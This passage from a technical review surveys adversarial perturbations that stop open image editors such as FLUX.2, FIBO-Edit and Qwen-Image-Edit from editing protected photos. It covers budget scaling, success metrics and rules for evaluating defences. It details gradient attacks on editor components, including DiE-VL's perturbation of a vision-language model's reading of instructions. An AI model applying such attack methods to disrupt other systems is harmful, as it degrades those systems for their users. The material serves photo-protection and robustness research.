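Human raters gave almost the same figures for VETO on FLUX.2, 0.7% and 7.3%. When the user could try five seeds, the overall rate of successful edits on FLUX.2 despite VETO rose only from 3.3% to 7.3%. A single perturbation can work on both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit if the attack combines their gradients. With 200 steps at 12/255, edit success was 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit.

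DeContext was at a disadvantage in this comparison, since it had 100 steps instead of its usual 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, the full 800 steps lowered edit success on FLUX.2 from 60.0% to 46.7% at 4/255, still far above VETO's 6.7%. On FIBO-Edit, DeContext left 10.0% and 29.3% of edits successful here, but 59.7% and 66.4% at the same budget in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Baseline results evidently depend a lot on the pictures, the instructions and how researchers adapt an attack to a new model.

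### Does the direction of the change matter?

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared minimising and maximising attention to the photo, using the same double-stream blocks of Kontext, budget and number of steps. Edit success was 80.7% when they minimised attention and 5.1% when they maximised it. DeContext also lowers attention, but in the single-stream blocks, and it cut success on the same pictures to 24.9%. An ablation in *DeContext as Defense* had already found that lowering attention is much less effective in the double-stream blocks, where face similarity was 0.52 instead of 0.13.

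The choice of blocks doesn't fully explain the results either. Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's entropy loss with one that lowers attention, still in the first double-stream block of FLUX.2, and edit success rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%. On FIBO-Edit it rose from 10.0% to 29.3%. Lowering, raising and blurring attention can all stop edits, though not equally well on every model. This is probably because each part of the output needs to draw on the right part of the photo, and a large enough disturbance in any direction prevents that.

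Another result from the same study suggests that these losses only roughly predict whether an edit will fail. VETO's calculation uses the photo twice, as the source and as the noisy substitute for the output. The complete gradient of the loss is more accurate than the gradient through the substitute alone, but following it on FLUX.2 gave a weaker attack, with 18.7% of edits still successful compared with 3.3%.

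### Attacking the model that reads the instruction

Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit process the photo with an encoder and also pass it, along with the instruction, to Qwen2.5-VL, a pretrained vision-language model. The image generator uses this model's internal representations to determine what to change. *DiE-VL* attacks only Qwen2.5-VL and never uses the image generators.

Qwen2.5-VL processes the photo before the instruction, and each token takes in information from the tokens before it. A perturbation in the photo can therefore change how the model represents the instruction. The attack compares the representations for the perturbed photo with those for the original one and solves

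minimise 0.4 · cos(image tokens) + 0.6 · cos(instruction tokens) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where cos is the average cosine similarity between corresponding tokens, combined over four of the model's 28 layers. The attack runs for 3,000 steps and draws from 60 combinations of system prompts and editing instructions, choosing more often those that the perturbation has disturbed least.

The test gave both editors the same 100 perturbed photos, with two new instructions for each photo and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Another vision-language model scored each edit from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction while keeping the rest of the picture.

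| Attack | Computed on | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| AdvDM, adapted to the encoder | Step1X-Edit's encoder | 8.15 | 9.16 |
| EditShield | Step1X-Edit's encoder | 8.78 | 9.29 |
| DeContext | Step1X-Edit's transformer | 6.94 | 8.49 |
| NullEdit | vision-language model | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | vision-language model | 1.10 | 2.39 |

PhotoGuard wasn't part of this test, but the two other encoder attacks had almost no effect, even on the editor whose encoder they targeted. Encoder attacks aren't designed to disturb the second route, so the vision-language model may still provide the generator with usable information about the photo and the request. NullEdit also targets this route, by pulling the representations towards those for an instruction to change nothing, but it had much less effect than DiE-VL.

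The comparison probably understates how effective DeContext is, because it ran for 200 steps instead of 800. It lowered face similarity on Step1X-Edit from 0.60 to 0.33 in this test, compared with 0.62 to 0.13 in the original study. The Qwen-Image-Edit column also puts attacks on Step1X-Edit's own components at a disadvantage, because they have to transfer to a different editor, while DiE-VL targets a component that both editors share.

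Disturbing the instruction appears to matter more than disturbing the image. In a test of different loss weights, the average score over both editors was about 5.3 with the image part alone, 3.3 with the instruction part alone and 1.7 with the default mix of the two. The vision-language model thus makes these editors less sensitive to attacks on the encoder but gives attackers a new target.

### More robust, or only harder for old attacks?

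Neither their size nor their transformer denoisers have made these editors robust to an attacker who has their weights. They mostly resist older attacks, while attacks designed for them still work. On FLUX.2, a perturbation of at most 4/255 stops more than 90% of edits, and even PhotoGuard's encoder attack works at 12/255. Kontext resists PhotoGuard but not DeContext or the copying attack. FIBO-Edit is the hardest of the three to attack, but VETO still lowers its editing success rate to between 5% and 15% at 12/255.

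It is harder to say whether they are more or less robust than U-Net editors, because these studies don't compare the best attacks on each type using the same photos, budget and measure of success. The nearest comparison is in *DeContext as Defense*, which also ran FaceLock, an attack on the U-Net editor InstructPix2Pix, at ε = 0.1. Face similarity after FaceLock was 0.51 on CelebA-HQ and 0.19 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for DeContext on Kontext. These figures don't suggest that Kontext is more robust, but they don't include InstructPix2Pix's score on unprotected photos. They also apply only to files left unaltered after protection, and *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) found that published protections can lose most of their effect on FLUX.2 editors when a large photo is shrunk.

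### Closed commercial editors

All four attacks need the weights of the editor or of its vision-language model, and their tests use only openly available models, not closed commercial editors. Nasery and colleagues tested perturbations on commercial services and found that even a method tuned for transfer was ineffective. Their own method, MIRAGE, makes a photo trigger the service's moderation filter, so the service refuses the edit. This can protect the photo, but it exposes a weakness in the filter and doesn't show how the editor behind it would respond to a white-box attack.

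## How does the damage grow with the perturbation budget?

Most of the attacks described so far used a single budget, so their results don't show whether a smaller perturbation would have done nearly as much damage, or whether a model that withstood the attack would have failed under a slightly larger one. Six studies varied the budget on ordinarily trained models. Their results are easier to interpret when compared with those of an inpainter simple enough that its worst case can be calculated exactly.

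### The worst case of a linear inpainter

Suppose an inpainter fills in a missing pixel with a weighted sum of n known pixel values:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker adds δᵢ to each known value, y changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. As with the linear unit in the first section, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The largest possible change is therefore

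max |Δy| = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

The damage grows linearly with the perturbation budget ε, and the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the inpainter's weights. An inpainter that averages 100 known values has 100 weights of 0.01, so its slope is 1 and the filled pixel can shift by at most ε. Another inpainter has 55 weights of 0.1 and 45 weights of −0.1. Its weights also add up to 1, so both inpainters fill a hole in an evenly grey picture with the same grey. But the second has a slope of 10, so at ε = 8/255 its filled pixel can shift by 0.31, almost a third of the way from black to white.

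Negative weights have a use. They allow an inpainter to continue a gradient into the hole, where an average would flatten it.

A real hole has many pixels, each with its own weights, so a single perturbation usually can't do the most possible damage to all of them at once. The worst case for the whole fill is therefore usually smaller than the sum of the single-pixel worst cases.

### The same budget as a Euclidean length

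Some work on robustness limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, instead of the largest single change. A perturbation that changes all n values by the full ε has the length

‖δ‖₂ = ε · √n

A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so changing every value by ε gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √786,432 ≈ 887 times ε. At ε = 8/255, that is about 27.8. Turning a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels from black to white, which anyone would notice, gives the same length, but few people would notice the change when it is spread over the whole picture.

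The length also depends on the size of the picture. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same ε gives a length of 55.6. If the attacker perturbs only a face that covers a tenth of the smaller picture, the length is 8.8. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore differ a lot in how much they change the photo overall.

### Why deep networks level off

For a very small perturbation, a deep network behaves much like the linear inpainter, with its gradient acting as the weights. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* uses this approximation for an editor's encoder in its theoretical analysis. Larger perturbations change the gradient. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and a perturbation can switch these units on or off. Each switch changes the effective weights between photo and output, which can flatten the curve or make it steeper for a while.

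Eventually the curve has to flatten, because pixel values end at black and white. Even the second linear inpainter reaches this limit when a mid-grey pixel shifts by 0.5, at ε = 0.05 or about 13/255. Inside a deep network, normalisation layers add another limit by rescaling features to a standard size. If a stands for the features of the clean photo and εb for the disturbance, then

(a + εb) / ‖a + εb‖ → b / ‖b‖ as ε grows

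Once the disturbance outweighs the photo's own features, doubling it changes almost nothing in the layers that follow.

The measures of damage have limits too. An edit success rate can't fall below zero, and PSNR has a practical floor. Two unrelated pictures whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 have a PSNR of about 9 decibels, so an attack that makes the output unrelated to the clean one lowers the PSNR to about that level.

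If the output error grows in proportion to the perturbation budget, doubling the budget doubles the error and quadruples the squared error, which lowers PSNR by 6 decibels on any pixel scale. A smaller drop means that the error is levelling off.

The worst possible damage cannot shrink as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Some measured curves still show less damage at larger budgets. In those cases, the attack may have missed the most damaging perturbation, the damage metric may differ from the loss the attack optimises, or the sample may be too small.

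### Six studies that varied the budget

Khachaturov and colleagues tested markpainting, their attack that steers an inpainting model's fill towards a chosen picture, at six budgets from 0 to 0.3. Ruiz and colleagues attacked GANimation, a network that changes facial expressions, at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1. Choi and colleagues tested DiffusionGuard at five budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

The other three studies date from 2026. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues computed a single perturbation against two very different models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the face-editing GAN StarGAN v2. The attack pulls a face photo's features in both models towards those of a fixed pattern, such as high-contrast stripes. It scales the two gradients to the same length before adding them, so neither model dominates.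 Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared edits by MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM computed at several image sizes.

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* introduces SRIM, an attack that pushes the photo's encoding away from its original value. The test used 40 large photos, shrunk before editing, and the smallest version of FLUX.2-klein, which has four billion parameters. It compared SRIM with a version of Mist adapted to the same conditions. Grebe and colleagues tested VETO, which blurs attention between photo and output, at five perturbation budgets on 30 pictures per editor.

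| Study | Model and attack | Measure of effect | Effect at each budget | Visibility of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khachaturov and colleagues | EdgeConnect, markpainting | loss to the target (lower = more effect) | 0: 0.422; 0.05: 0.216; 0.3: 0.089 | usually invisible at 0.05, obvious at 0.3 |
| Khachaturov and colleagues | GMCNN, markpainting | loss to the target (lower = more effect) | 0: 0.721; 0.05: 0.579; 0.3: 0.533 | same |
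| Ruiz and colleagues | GANimation, 20-step attack | outputs disrupted | 0.05: 34.9%; 0.1: 93.9% | PSNR at least 32 and 26, if pixel values run from −1 to 1 |
| Choi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion inpainting, DiffusionGuard | PSNR between edits | 6/255 has about the effect of PhotoGuard at 16/255 | changes only the sensitive region |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SDEdit | MS-SSIM (lower = more effect) | 0: 0.85; 2/255: 0.65; 4/255: 0.58; 8/255: 0.48; 16/255: 0.40 | PSNR at least 42, 36, 30 and 24 |
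| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | StarGAN v2 | MS-SSIM (lower = more effect) | 0: 1.00; 2/255: 0.59; 4/255: 0.55; 8/255: 0.43; 16/255: 0.29 | same |
| *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* | FLUX.2-klein, SRIM | LPIPS between edits (higher = more effect) | 2/255: 0.356; 4/255: 0.429; 6/255: 0.461; 8/255: 0.482 | PSNR 43.3, 37.8, 34.9 and 32.7 |
| *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* | FLUX.2-klein, Mist | LPIPS between edits (higher = more effect) | 2/255: 0.175; 4/255: 0.242; 6/255: 0.288; 8/255: 0.321 | PSNR 43.8, 38.5, 35.6 and 33.3 |
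| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX.2, VETO | edit success | 0: 80.0%; 4/255: 6.7%; 8/255: 3.3%; 12/255: 0%; 16/255: 3.3%; 32/255: 3.3% | LPIPS 0.04, 0.15, 0.26, 0.36 and 0.69 |
| Grebe and colleagues | FIBO-Edit, VETO | edit success | 0: 56.7%; 4/255: 26.7%; 8/255: 10.0%; 12/255: 6.7%; 16/255: 6.7%; 32/255: 0% | LPIPS 0.04, 0.14, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.51 |

"At least" marks a calculated minimum, the PSNR if every value changed by the full budget.

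Most rows in the table can't be meaningfully compared because they use different measures. Even the LPIPS scores differ in what they compare, which is two edits in the FLUX.2-klein rows but the photo and its perturbed copy in the VETO rows. GANimation's 93.9% isn't equivalent to a failure rate for FLUX.2, because it is the percentage of outputs beyond a pixel distance, not of failed edits.

The curves also start from different values, so their shapes are more informative than their heights. SDEdit scores only 0.85 without any attack, probably because it adds random noise to the photo. For three of the six inpainters, including GMCNN, the markpainting loss is about 0.18 even between two identical fills, where it should be zero.

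### The first few levels do most of the damage

Damage grows fastest at small budgets. At 0.05, a sixth of its largest budget, markpainting achieves 62% of its total effect on EdgeConnect. At 2/255, SRIM achieves 74% of its 8/255 effect. At the same budget, the perturbation by Zhang, Gao and colleagues achieves 46% of its 16/255 effect on MS-SSIM for SDEdit and 58% for StarGAN v2.

The 6-decibel test gives the same result. Between 2/255 and 16/255, each doubling of the budget lowers the PSNR of SDEdit's output by only 0.9 to 1.4 decibels. For EdgeConnect, each doubling from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the squared distance from the clean fill by the equivalent of about 1.6 decibels.

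Another inpainter, CRFILL, comes closest to a linear response. When the budget rises from 0.03 to 0.05, the squared distance from its clean fill grows by 4.1 decibels, compared with 4.4 for a linear network. Doubling the budget to 0.1 adds another 4.1 decibels instead of 6, and doubling it again adds 2.2. Markpainting optimises towards a target and doesn't try to maximise this distance, so these figures measure a side effect of the method, not the worst case.

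The cutoff exaggerates GANimation's jump from 34.9% to 93.9%, which looks like the opposite of levelling off. The average squared distance rose from 0.046 at the smaller budget, just under the cutoff of 0.05, to 0.098 at the larger one, so a moderate increase was enough to put most outputs above the cutoff. This 2.1-fold increase is about half the fourfold growth of a linear network.

The number of steps also mattered. With a single step, doubling the budget raised GANimation's average only from 0.017 to 0.024 and disrupted 1.5% of outputs. Twenty steps at 0.05 did nearly twice as much damage as one step at 0.1.

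None of the 2026 studies measures how the damage grows at the smallest budgets. VETO lowers FLUX.2's edit success from 80.0% with no perturbation to 6.7% at 4/255, but Grebe and colleagues tested nothing in between. The other two studies start at 2/255, where much of the damage has already happened. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole levels, so 1/255 is the smallest budget that can survive saving, and it would be useful to test.

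### Easy to disturb, hard to steer

The attack changes GMCNN's fill more than that of any other model in the test but doesn't bring it much closer to the target colour, so GMCNN's nearly flat curve doesn't mean it is robust. At a budget of 0.03, the mean squared distance between its attacked and clean fills is 0.73, compared with 0.07 for CRFILL and 0.02 for Generative, which appear to use the same pixel scale. The remaining three inpainters also change less than GMCNN, even after a correction for their probable difference in scale.

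The results for GMCNN vary widely between photos and targets, so the average of 0.73 is rough. Still, it shows that the earlier finding that the newer inpainters were less resistant to markpainting applies to steering a fill toward a target, not to disturbing it. Both 2018 models are hard to steer, but one is the easiest of the six to disturb and the other is among the hardest. The loss to the target would therefore mislead a developer who wants to know whether a perturbation can spoil a fill.

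### When the model or the attack matters more than the budget

The choice of model can affect the damage more than a sixfold increase in budget does. Markpainting lowers the loss by 49% for EdgeConnect at a budget of 0.05, but by only 26% for GMCNN at 0.3. The two face editors tested by Ruiz and colleagues differ even more. StarGAN's average squared distance at 0.05 is about 16 times GANimation's at 0.1.

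Current editors show similar gaps. VETO reduces edit success to 6.7% at 4/255 on FLUX.2 but needs 12/255 to reach the same rate on FIBO-Edit. In larger samples of 150 edits, PhotoGuard's encoder attack left 35.3% of FIBO-Edit's same-scene edits successful even at 32/255, about twice the share it left on FLUX.2 at 12/255.

The choice of attack can also matter more than the budget. SRIM does more damage to FLUX.2-klein at 2/255 than Mist does at 8/255. SRIM's effect is 2.0 times Mist's at the smallest budget but 1.5 times at the largest, because Mist's damage is still increasing while SRIM's has begun to level off. A well-chosen loss therefore seems to matter most at small budgets.

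Choi and colleagues likewise found that DiffusionGuard needs only 6/255 to match PhotoGuard at 16/255. In both comparisons, the team that developed the newer attack also ran the older one, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. The large differences between models are more convincing because they appear across several attacks and studies.

An attacker can also use one perturbation against several models. When markpainting targets all six inpainters with a single picture at a budget of 0.1, EdgeConnect's loss to the target is 0.212, about the same as with a dedicated attack at 0.05. The attack weakens much less on the other inpainters. For CRFILL, the loss is 0.319 with the joint attack and 0.316 with the dedicated one. The joint attack ran for 500 steps instead of 100, which may have made up for some of the effect lost by targeting six models at once.

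Grebe and colleagues found that a larger budget mainly helps against the more resistant model, FIBO-Edit. With 200 steps and a joint perturbation for both editors, raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 cut edit success on FIBO-Edit from 20.3% to 7.7% but made no difference on FLUX.2. Doubling the steps to 400 made hardly any difference at either budget.

### Visibility against effect

The nominal budget caps the perturbation, but an attack may use much less than it allows. Grebe and colleagues ran DeContext, the attack that lowers attention to the photo, for 100 steps at budgets up to 32/255. At 32/255, the perturbed photos had a PSNR of about 30 decibels, so the typical change was about eight levels out of the 32 allowed. VETO came much closer to its limit at 4/255, with a typical change of 3.7 levels.

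DeContext's curve on FLUX.2 is accordingly flat with 100 steps, where success fell only from 43.3% at 8/255 to 40.0% at 32/255. With 800 steps at 32/255, success fell to 6.7%, while the LPIPS between the photo and its perturbed copy rose from 0.21 to 0.51. The 100-step attack evidently left most of the larger budget unused, so its flat curve is weak evidence of how robust FLUX.2 is. The cause may be that the attack draws a new instruction at each step and later steps undo earlier ones.

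An owner protecting a photo has to weigh the protection a perturbation provides against how visibly it changes the photo. On FLUX.2, raising VETO's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 more than triples the LPIPS of the perturbation and prevents one more edit out of 30. On FIBO-Edit, the same increase prevents five more. Raising the budget beyond 12/255 adds little protection on either editor and clearly degrades the photo.

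Grebe and colleagues turn this trade-off into a score,

D = √( LPIPS² + (S/S₀)² )

where S is edit success with the perturbation and S₀ is success without it. Lower values are better. Over their full set of 300 pictures, the score selects 4/255 for VETO on FLUX.2 and 12/255 on FIBO-Edit. It treats an LPIPS of 0.1 as equally bad as letting a tenth of the otherwise successful edits through. That exchange rate is a convention, and an owner with a sensitive photo could reasonably choose a larger budget.

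Comparing attacks by visibility changes some rankings. On FIBO-Edit, VETO has no clear advantage for edits that keep the original scene. On 300 pictures from another collection, AnyEdit, similar shares of edits succeeded under both attacks at 12/255, 9.0% for DeContext and 9.7% for VETO, but DeContext's perturbation was less visible (LPIPS 0.28 against 0.33). For edits that move the subject to a new scene, VETO still leads at nearly equal visibility, with 14.7% of edits succeeding against 25.3% for DeContext.

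The same pixel budget can be more visible in some photos than in others. At 4/255, VETO's perturbation has a PSNR of about 37 decibels on both VetoBench and AnyEdit, but its LPIPS is 0.05 on VetoBench and 0.12 on AnyEdit. Visibility also depends on the perturbation's pattern. At 4/255, SRIM and a version of PhotoGuard had similar PSNRs on large photos, 38.0 and 39.2 decibels. After the original and perturbed photos were shrunk to one megapixel, SRIM's LPIPS was 0.21 and PhotoGuard's was 0.07. SRIM's perturbation is designed to survive shrinking, so it also stays visible in the smaller photo.

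That extra visibility doesn't explain SRIM's lead. At an LPIPS of 0.10, SRIM changed the edits by 0.341 at the least favourable picture size, compared with 0.159 for the best older method.

Photos also differ in how much perturbation they need. For each VetoBench picture, Grebe and colleagues found the smallest tested budget at which VETO stopped the edit. On FLUX.2, 290 of the 300 pictures needed no more than 4/255. On FIBO-Edit, choosing the budget picture by picture would have lowered edit success from 10.0% to 0.7% and average LPIPS from 0.25 to 0.11. An owner can't choose this way in practice, because that requires knowing the instruction and seeing the finished edit. The method also counts edits that fail by chance, since only one of the five budgets has to work. Still, a uniform budget of 12/255 clearly alters many photos more than their protection requires.

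## Does a changed output mean that the edit failed?

Many of the results so far are based on the distance between an edit of the perturbed photo and an edit of the original, made with the same instruction and seed. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* and *GuardDoor* (2025), which protects photos through a backdoor in the model, both count a large distance as a successful defence. A large distance shows that the perturbation had an effect, but not whether the person editing the photo got the picture they wanted.

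*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an editor was told to "make her a witch". From the unprotected photo, it produced a woman in heavy witch makeup. Two protections changed that result by very different amounts, with PSNRs of 14.5 and 21.3 decibels, but both edits still showed a witch, for example by using a pointed hat instead of the makeup.

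An edit can also fail when the output barely changes. If the instruction is to add an earring and the attack makes the editor return the photo unedited, the output differs from the clean edit in only a few pixels. The distance between them is close to zero, even though the edit failed completely.

To avoid both errors, Dong and colleagues introduced the immunization success rate, the share of edits that two vision-language models both count as failed. *SPIN* reports this rate next to LPIPS, here for Stable Diffusion 3 with the known instructions:

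| Perturbation | LPIPS between edits | Immunization success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.280 | – |
| EditShield | 0.318 | 60% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.325 | 58% |
| Mist | 0.525 | 56% |
| AdvDM | 0.539 | 84% |
| SPIN | 0.673 | 90% |

Mist changes the edits much more than PhotoGuard does but stops no more of them. AdvDM and Mist change the edits by almost the same amount, but their success rates differ by 28 points.

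The gap is even clearer for HQ-Edit, another editor that Dong and colleagues tested. With new instructions, all eight protections lowered the PSNR between edits to 8.5–9.2 decibels, about the level for two unrelated pictures, but the immunization success rate was only 45% to 71%.

### The distance between two clean edits

A distance needs a baseline. For a random editor, the natural one is the distance between two edits of the same untouched photo with different seeds s and s′:

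B = E[ d( f(x, c, s), f(x, c, s′) ) ]

The usual score for an attack is

A = E[ d( f(x + δ, c, s), f(x, c, s) ) ]

If A is smaller than B, the perturbation changes the output less than rerunning the edit with a different seed would. Using the same seed for both edits in A isolates the perturbation's effect but doesn't show whether that effect is large.

Even if A is greater than B, the edit may not have failed, since the new pictures may be just as good. A fairer comparison is to edit both photos with many independent seeds, take the average distance between an edit of the clean photo and an edit of the perturbed one, and subtract the average distance between two edits of the same photo. The result is zero if both photos produce the same range of pictures.

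Editor studies rarely report B. The nearest substitute in *SPIN* is random noise at the same budget, with the seed held fixed. On Stable Diffusion 3, this noise alone produces almost nine tenths of EditShield's LPIPS. On InstructPix2Pix, it produces an LPIPS of only 0.195, compared with 0.559 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack, so the attack clearly has an effect beyond that of noise. B is probably higher than these noise figures, because a new seed replaces all of the editor's starting noise.

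Steady benchmark averages can't replace this baseline, because averaging over many photos hides how much two edits of a single photo differ. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), on a fast editing method, repeats a whole benchmark with eleven seeds, and the average PSNR has a standard deviation of only 0.084 decibels across those runs.

### Do protected photos follow the prompt less well?

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two edits matched the prompt, rather than how much they differed from each other. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five fixed seeds and PhotoGuard's default editing settings.

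For their main test, the researchers used PhotoGuard to protect images from Flickr8k, a collection of more than 8,000 captioned everyday photos. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one caption per photo into two prompts, one close to the original caption and one far from it. For "A young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin", the close prompt was "A young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house" and the far prompt was "Two cats lounging on a couch". The researchers checked the prompts by hand.

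A second test used prompts to change the style of the image. The prompts for photos protected with PhotoGuard covered seven styles, including Cubism and Baroque. Each prompt for the WikiArt paintings, which were protected with Mist or with Glaze, a similar tool for artists, named a random unrelated style.

Two scores measured the match between picture and prompt. CLIP-S is a rescaled CLIP similarity, and PAC-S++ comes from a related network whose training also included generated examples. With S for either score, the relative change is

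[ S(edit of protected photo, prompt) − S(edit of clean photo, prompt) ] / S(edit of clean photo, prompt)

A positive value means that the protected photo gave the better match. The table shows how often the change was zero or positive.

| Test | Protection | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, close prompts | PhotoGuard | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Photos, far prompts | PhotoGuard | 61.5% | 67.8% |
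| Photos, change of style | PhotoGuard | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Paintings, change of style | Mist | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Paintings, change of style | Glaze | 54.1% | 56.9% |

In every test, the edits of most protected pictures followed the prompt at least as well as the edits of the originals. The edits of the everyday photos also scored better on average than the source photos on BRISQUE, a quality measure that needs no reference picture (17.9 versus 22.3, where lower is better).

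Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way diffusion models replace noisy areas with new content that fits the prompt and leave clean areas alone. A protected photo's code stays noisier throughout the process, which gives the prompt more influence. To check this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise (standard deviation 5), and the average match with the prompt again improved for both kinds of prompt and on both scores.

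A protection with no effect would score about 50% in the table, or slightly more because ties count. The 54% for close prompts is therefore a small effect, though unlikely to be chance with 8,000 photos, while the 78% for changes of style is substantial. These results are good evidence that the three protections don't stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from following a prompt.

These results are weaker evidence that protection helps the person editing the photo. Tang and colleagues consider misuse successful only if the output also keeps some content from the photo, which neither score measures. A perturbation that hides the photo from the model leaves the model freer to follow the prompt, so the scores can rise even as the person in the photo disappears from the output. The effect is larger for far prompts than for close ones, which fits this explanation.

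DeContext shows the same pattern on FLUX.1 Kontext. In the portrait test by Abdel Magid and colleagues, most of the edits failed and the faces looked much less like the originals. Yet DeContext raised PickScore, a learned measure of how well a picture matches its caption, from 21.05 to 21.84.

The direction of the effect isn't settled either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, found that random noise and the encoder attack both slightly *lowered* the CLIP score.

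### Thresholds, CLIP scores, people and AI judges

A threshold on pixel error gives a yes-or-no answer, but it has the same faults as the distance it is based on. Ruiz and colleagues set theirs at a mean squared error of 0.05. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, brightening the whole picture by 29 levels out of 255 exceeds the threshold, even though the edit is intact. An error of 80 levels confined to a face that fills a tenth of the picture stays below it.

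On that scale, the threshold corresponds to a PSNR of 19.0 decibels. In *SPIN*, random noise alone lowers the PSNR of edits to 20.8 decibels on Stable Diffusion 3 and 19.8 on InstructPix2Pix. So a cutoff that works for a deterministic GAN is close to the PSNR that random noise alone produces in a diffusion editor. Cutoffs also exaggerate small differences between results near the threshold, as they did for GANimation and do again for the StarGAN defences discussed later.

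CLIP similarity takes the request into account, but it responds more to the overall subject than to details. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an unedited photo scores higher against a description including "wears a crown" than a correct edit with the crown. Directional similarity reduces this problem but can still fall when edits succeed. In tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, PhotoGuard lowered it from 0.243 to 0.211 on FIBO-Edit's portraits, although edit success rose slightly.

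People can judge whether an edit does what the instruction asked, but they are slow and don't always agree. Grebe and colleagues collected one human rating for each of 9,000 edits, then had five people rate the same 300 edits. On average, two raters agreed on 82% of these, but on only 63% of FIBO-Edit's edits of unprotected photos. Many attacked edits are obvious failures, while edits of unprotected photos are more often borderline.

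Vision-language models are faster, and their quality varies. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the majority of the five raters on 87% of edits, and Qwen3-VL-32B on 72%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement with the majority, corrected for chance (κ), was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.37 for Qwen. The correction matters most when nearly all edits fail. For VETO on FLUX.2, Gemini agreed with the majority on 96.7% of edits, but κ was zero because a judge that rejected every edit would have agreed about as often.

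Judges also differ in strictness. People accepted 86.0% of FIBO-Edit's unprotected same-scene edits, while Gemini accepted 67.3%. Both ranked the attacks in nearly the same order, so comparing attacks within one study is safer than comparing success rates across studies. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model as their judge, which may partly explain why their success rates for DeContext on FIBO-Edit are much higher than those of Grebe and colleagues.

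Edits can also fail when the photo is unprotected. FIBO-Edit failed 51% of VetoBench's new-scene edits without any perturbation. Those failures would all count toward an immunization success rate, so readers can't tell how much the protection contributed unless researchers also report the same rate for unprotected photos. The main comparisons in *SPIN* and by Dong and colleagues don't include it, so part of the 56 to 60% success rate for the weaker attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 may come from edits that would have failed anyway.

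A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how badly an edit failed. At a perturbation budget of 12/255 on FIBO-Edit, almost the same share of AnyEdit's edits succeeded against DeContext as against VETO. But the outputs' average score from EditReward, a network that rates edit quality, was 0.39 after DeContext and −0.10 after VETO.

### Rules for testing a defence

Even with a good measure, a defence can look strong because the attack on it was weak. A test first needs an adaptive attack or, for a protective perturbation, a determined attempt to get around it. *CAT* (2025), which studies models retrained on someone's pictures, distinguishes between two such attempts, cleaning the protected photos and adapting the model to them. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their protection against ordinary processing or deliberate removal.

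The attack also needs enough steps and several random starts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tests small classifiers of clothing pictures by running PGD for 20 steps from each of three random starts and keeping the worst result for each picture. A smooth attack can't replace this test, because loss curves and gradient directions looked similar for adversarially trained classifiers whose robustness differed considerably.

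Studies of editing models usually don't restart the attack from different starting points. SPIN and VETO, for example, both start from a zero perturbation. Running an attack for more steps doesn't always make it stronger. When Grebe and colleagues gave DeContext 800 steps instead of 100, it became much stronger on FLUX.2 but weaker on FIBO-Edit at 16/255, where edit success rose from 13.3% to 30.0%. The FIBO-Edit test had only 30 pictures, so chance may explain part of the rise. Even so, a careful evaluation would try several step counts and keep the strongest attack.

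When the editor's output depends on a random seed, the attack should also average its gradient over several seeds, as in expectation over transformation. With K seeds, the random error in the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Researchers should choose among restarts using one set of seeds and report results on another, because a perturbation can do well on the first set by chance.

An edit that fails once can succeed on another attempt. On FLUX.2, one attempt succeeded for 31.3% of the photos that DeContext protected, and at least one of five succeeded for 51.7%. If attempts were independent and every photo had the same chance of being edited successfully, the second figure would have been about 85%, so some photos were much better protected than others, which a single average doesn't show.

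The last rule is to check for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose an editor first rounds every pixel to a coarse scale. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, yet a change that pushes pixels over a rounding boundary still gets through. Several signs give masking away:

- Random noise or a perturbation from another model does more damage than the white-box attack.
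- A much larger budget barely increases the damage, even though it would allow the attacker to replace the photo entirely.
- The attack suddenly works when a smooth approximation replaces the rounding step in the gradient computation.

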